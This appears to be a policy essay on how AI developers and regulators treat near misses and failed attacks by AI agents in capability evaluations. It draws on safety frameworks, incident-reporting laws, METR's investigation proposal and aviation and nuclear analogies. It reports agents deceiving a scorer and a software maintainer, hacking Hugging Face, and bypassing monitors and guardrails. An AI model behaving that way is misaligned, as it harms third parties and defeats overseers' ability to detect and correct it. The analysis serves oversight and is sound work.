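Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cyber capability if it automates either complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. An agent that finds and exploits such a flaw but then gets lost in the network has provided evidence for the second condition, even though it failed the attack.

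Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early signs more explicitly. Its early-warning tests have alert thresholds below the critical level, so that the company has time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Setting a lower threshold is sensible, but if the alert depends on a pass rate, a model that always stalls at the same late step will not trigger it.

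Under the 2024 second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, even with the resources of a realistic attacker. It also had to forecast informally whether the results would improve before the next round of tests. Partial progress matters for both requirements, because a result can be useful to an attacker before the attack is complete. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular Risk Reports, including the one that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed.

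None of these three versions requires the results to include the furthest step reached, so system cards differ. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives the furthest step on "Doing Life", while OpenAI's older card for GPT-4o mentions only unnamed substeps.

### Whether the law requires reports of near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, near misses can give a company reason to reassess its safety framework, but the company's duty to report to the EU's AI Office covers serious incidents. Failed attempts could still reach the regulator through another part of the code, which asks companies for random samples of a model's outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any full runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk. A run that stopped one step short of taking over a network would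 seem to qualify.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most kinds of incident on its list involve death, injury or another actual harm. Developers must also report one kind that doesn't require harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes cases where an evaluation was designed to draw out this behaviour.

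This provision might cover the agents that tried to fool OpenAI's scorer, because their test was about hacking, not deception. It probably would not cover the agent that deceived a software maintainer in AISI's test, because the maintainer was an outsider. It would not cover a run in which an agent completes 31 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" and then fails, because that agent has deceived nobody.

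New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 included certain events that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so it could have covered more near misses. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that reporting such incidents is still voluntary, and wants Congress to make it mandatory. OpenAI has also asked for national rules, including on incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Two legal experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the mandate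 and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They propose a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* in its *Updates*. METR proposes that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents act against human intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations.

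Investigators would first identify the models, the conditions and the active safeguards, and trace how the agent's reasoning changed. They would also examine whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model worked together, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

The investigators would then look for the cause. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

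METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. Its proposal is mainly about propensity, so it covers what drove the agent and whether the agent would have been willing to do worse. For a failed attempt, investigators should also assess the agent's capabilities by asking which steps it completed alone, which step it failed at, and whether it would have succeeded with another try.

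The first investigation after the proposal was narrower than METR had wanted. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited the independent researchers to the week of the attack and to a few days in its offices. The period they examined therefore excluded the failed break-in during the spreadsheet task on 8 May. OpenAI's own report covered the two months of earlier activity, but in less depth. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wider access for investigating Anthropic's own incidents, including transcripts from outside the period when they happened.

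The 8 May attempt also happened during training, when outside testers usually have no access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo recommends placing outside evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is taking steps to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but the dates support its argument, because a log that begins when a model is ready for release would have missed all the warnings.

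### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

A 1974 crash showed the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. That December, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

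The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Nuclear power had a similar missed warning. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed after about 20 minutes. In 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to block the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

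The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now runs an Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close such events came to damaging a reactor core. Analysts start with a model of what would have to go wrong at the plant to damage the core. They set the failure probability to 1 for whatever failed in the event, keep the normal probabilities for everything else, and recalculate the probability of core damage. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

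Evaluators could use the same method for a failed attack. Suppose malicious code reaches the public only if an agent creates believable false identities (a 20% chance), a maintainer approves its code (5%) and users install it before anybody notices (50%). The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. In one run, the agent creates the identities but the maintainer refuses the code. The evaluators then set the first chance to 100% and keep the other two, which gives 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

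The maintainer's refusal prevented harm on that occasion, but another maintainer might have approved the code. Evaluators who score only the outcome treat a safeguard that happened to work as though it would always work.

The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. The nuclear regulator has detailed models of each plant and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often maintainers approve malicious code, so the percentages for an AI attack would be rough guesses. An evaluator could use them to decide which incidents to investigate first, but should not put much trust in the exact figures.

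Unlike a stuck valve, an attacker can also look for places to do more damage, choose the weakest target and keep trying. An attacker with a 2.5% chance of success at each project would succeed at least once in 100 projects about 92% of the time, if the attempts were independent. An agent may also have failed because it lacked a skill that its successor has, whereas a nuclear plant usually changes slowly.

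AI tests also look more dangerous than ordinary use because evaluators deliberately switch off safeguards such as filters against hacking. If an analyst counted these safeguards as having failed, the risk estimate for the released product would be much too high. To estimate that risk, the analyst should use the filters' normal chance of failing.

Aviation also relies on a witness who wants to report. A pilot who makes a mistake knows about it and gains legal protection by admitting it. AI agents hardly ever report their own misconduct, and the company that runs them may not find out for days. When it does, it must decide whether to publish something that could delay its own product.

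### A rule for using the record

Given the evidence on failed attempts, a developer that claims to rule out a dangerous capability must explain why the attempts it relies on failed. If an agent completes a dangerous step even once, the developer must also test that step further before anyone reaches a verdict.

| What the record shows | What the developer should do next |
|---|---|
| The agent reached the hazardous step and failed many times in sound tests | Use this as evidence that it lacks that skill |
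| No run reached the hazardous step | Start new runs just before it |
| The agent failed for an unknown reason | Remove the likely causes one at a time and rerun |
| The agent completed the step once, without help | Repeat the step and measure how often it succeeds |
| The agent attempted something dangerous outside its task | Build a safe simulation of the act and test it directly |

The first requirement puts the burden of proof on whoever benefits from the claim. A developer has to show that enough sound attempts reached the hazardous step and failed, but it doesn't have to explain every failure, because large tests always produce some odd ones.

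The second requirement is needed because one run can be misleading. The agent may have guessed correctly or used a hint that the evaluator overlooked. To check, the evaluator can start 30 new runs from just before the step, with details such as passwords and addresses changed. If an agent succeeds at the step 10% of the time, it has only a 4% chance of failing all 30. Thirty failures would suggest that the first success was very lucky or depended on something missing from the new runs.

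*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a single bad action doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a harmless reason for it, and that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations. This is a good reason to investigate before concluding that a model is hostile. It is much less reassuring about capability, because an agent that breaks into a company's server in the belief that the server is part of an exercise has still shown that it can break in.

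A developer could use further testing as an excuse to put off acting on a result, calling it preliminary until after the release. To prevent this, the rule needs to require that, until the new tests are complete, the developer use the safeguards it would need if the agent had the capability. The developer then has a reason to finish the tests quickly, since a clear negative result would let it relax those safeguards.

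### False alarms, cost, secrecy and incentives

A rule that reacts to a single dangerous step could overwhelm the people who follow it. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models bypassed monitors and guardrails. Axios' sources said that most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. Reviewing 20,000 incidents for ten minutes each would take one person about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A large AI company could manage that, but investigating each incident for two months would take more than 3,000 years of work.

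Developers therefore have to sort the cases before they investigate them. They could group incidents by cause, then start with those in which the agent did something difficult, seriously exceeded what it was allowed to do, and had only one obstacle left before causing harm. Language models can help with the sorting, but they can both flag harmless cases and miss serious ones. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the models used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts were "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. A model this credulous could accept an agent's excuse and dismiss a real attack as harmless.

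Keeping the record should take little work compared with running the tests. Software can log the budget and many of the checkpoints. Finding the cause of each failure and rerunning the test take more work, but a developer needs to do this only for failures that it uses in a rule-out claim. A company that makes no such claim and applies the strongest safeguards anyway could skip most of this work.

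Published records might also help attackers. A record that an agent failed at step 12 doesn't explain how to carry out the first 11, so the danger is usually small for hacking. It is greater in biology, where an attacker who learns which step a model fails at can work out what kind of expert to hire. Kirgis and colleagues propose restricted access to transcripts and a public register of each benchmark's known problems, which would reveal far fewer sensitive details than the transcripts.

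But if the developer alone decides what to remove, it can hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data and so lack sensitive information, such as an agent's reasoning, that could explain an incident. A developer could publish a short version of each record and give the full one to a regulator, who could check whether the omissions were justified.

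The incentive not to look is harder to deal with. A developer that never searches its transcripts can truthfully say it knows of no dangerous acts. Requiring "unknown" in the record where nobody has searched would at least show that no search was done. Some organisations have already searched and published the result. For example, METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and has promised more detail.

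Anthropic's scan found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the search, but with only four, a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time. The scan's threshold also excludes less severe acts, which may include the early failed attempts that would give the most warning.

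Outside review helps only if the reviewers can publish what they find. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change. But readers can't learn about vetoed reviews, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

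Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. If developers had to pay for the harm their agents cause, they would have a stronger reason to find dangerous behaviour early, but they might also worry that a court would see from a detailed log of near misses that they had known about the danger. Aviation addressed this problem by protecting people who report promptly. A law on AI could similarly bar regulators from punishing a developer for a near miss it reports on time, while leaving it liable for actual harm and for near misses it conceals.
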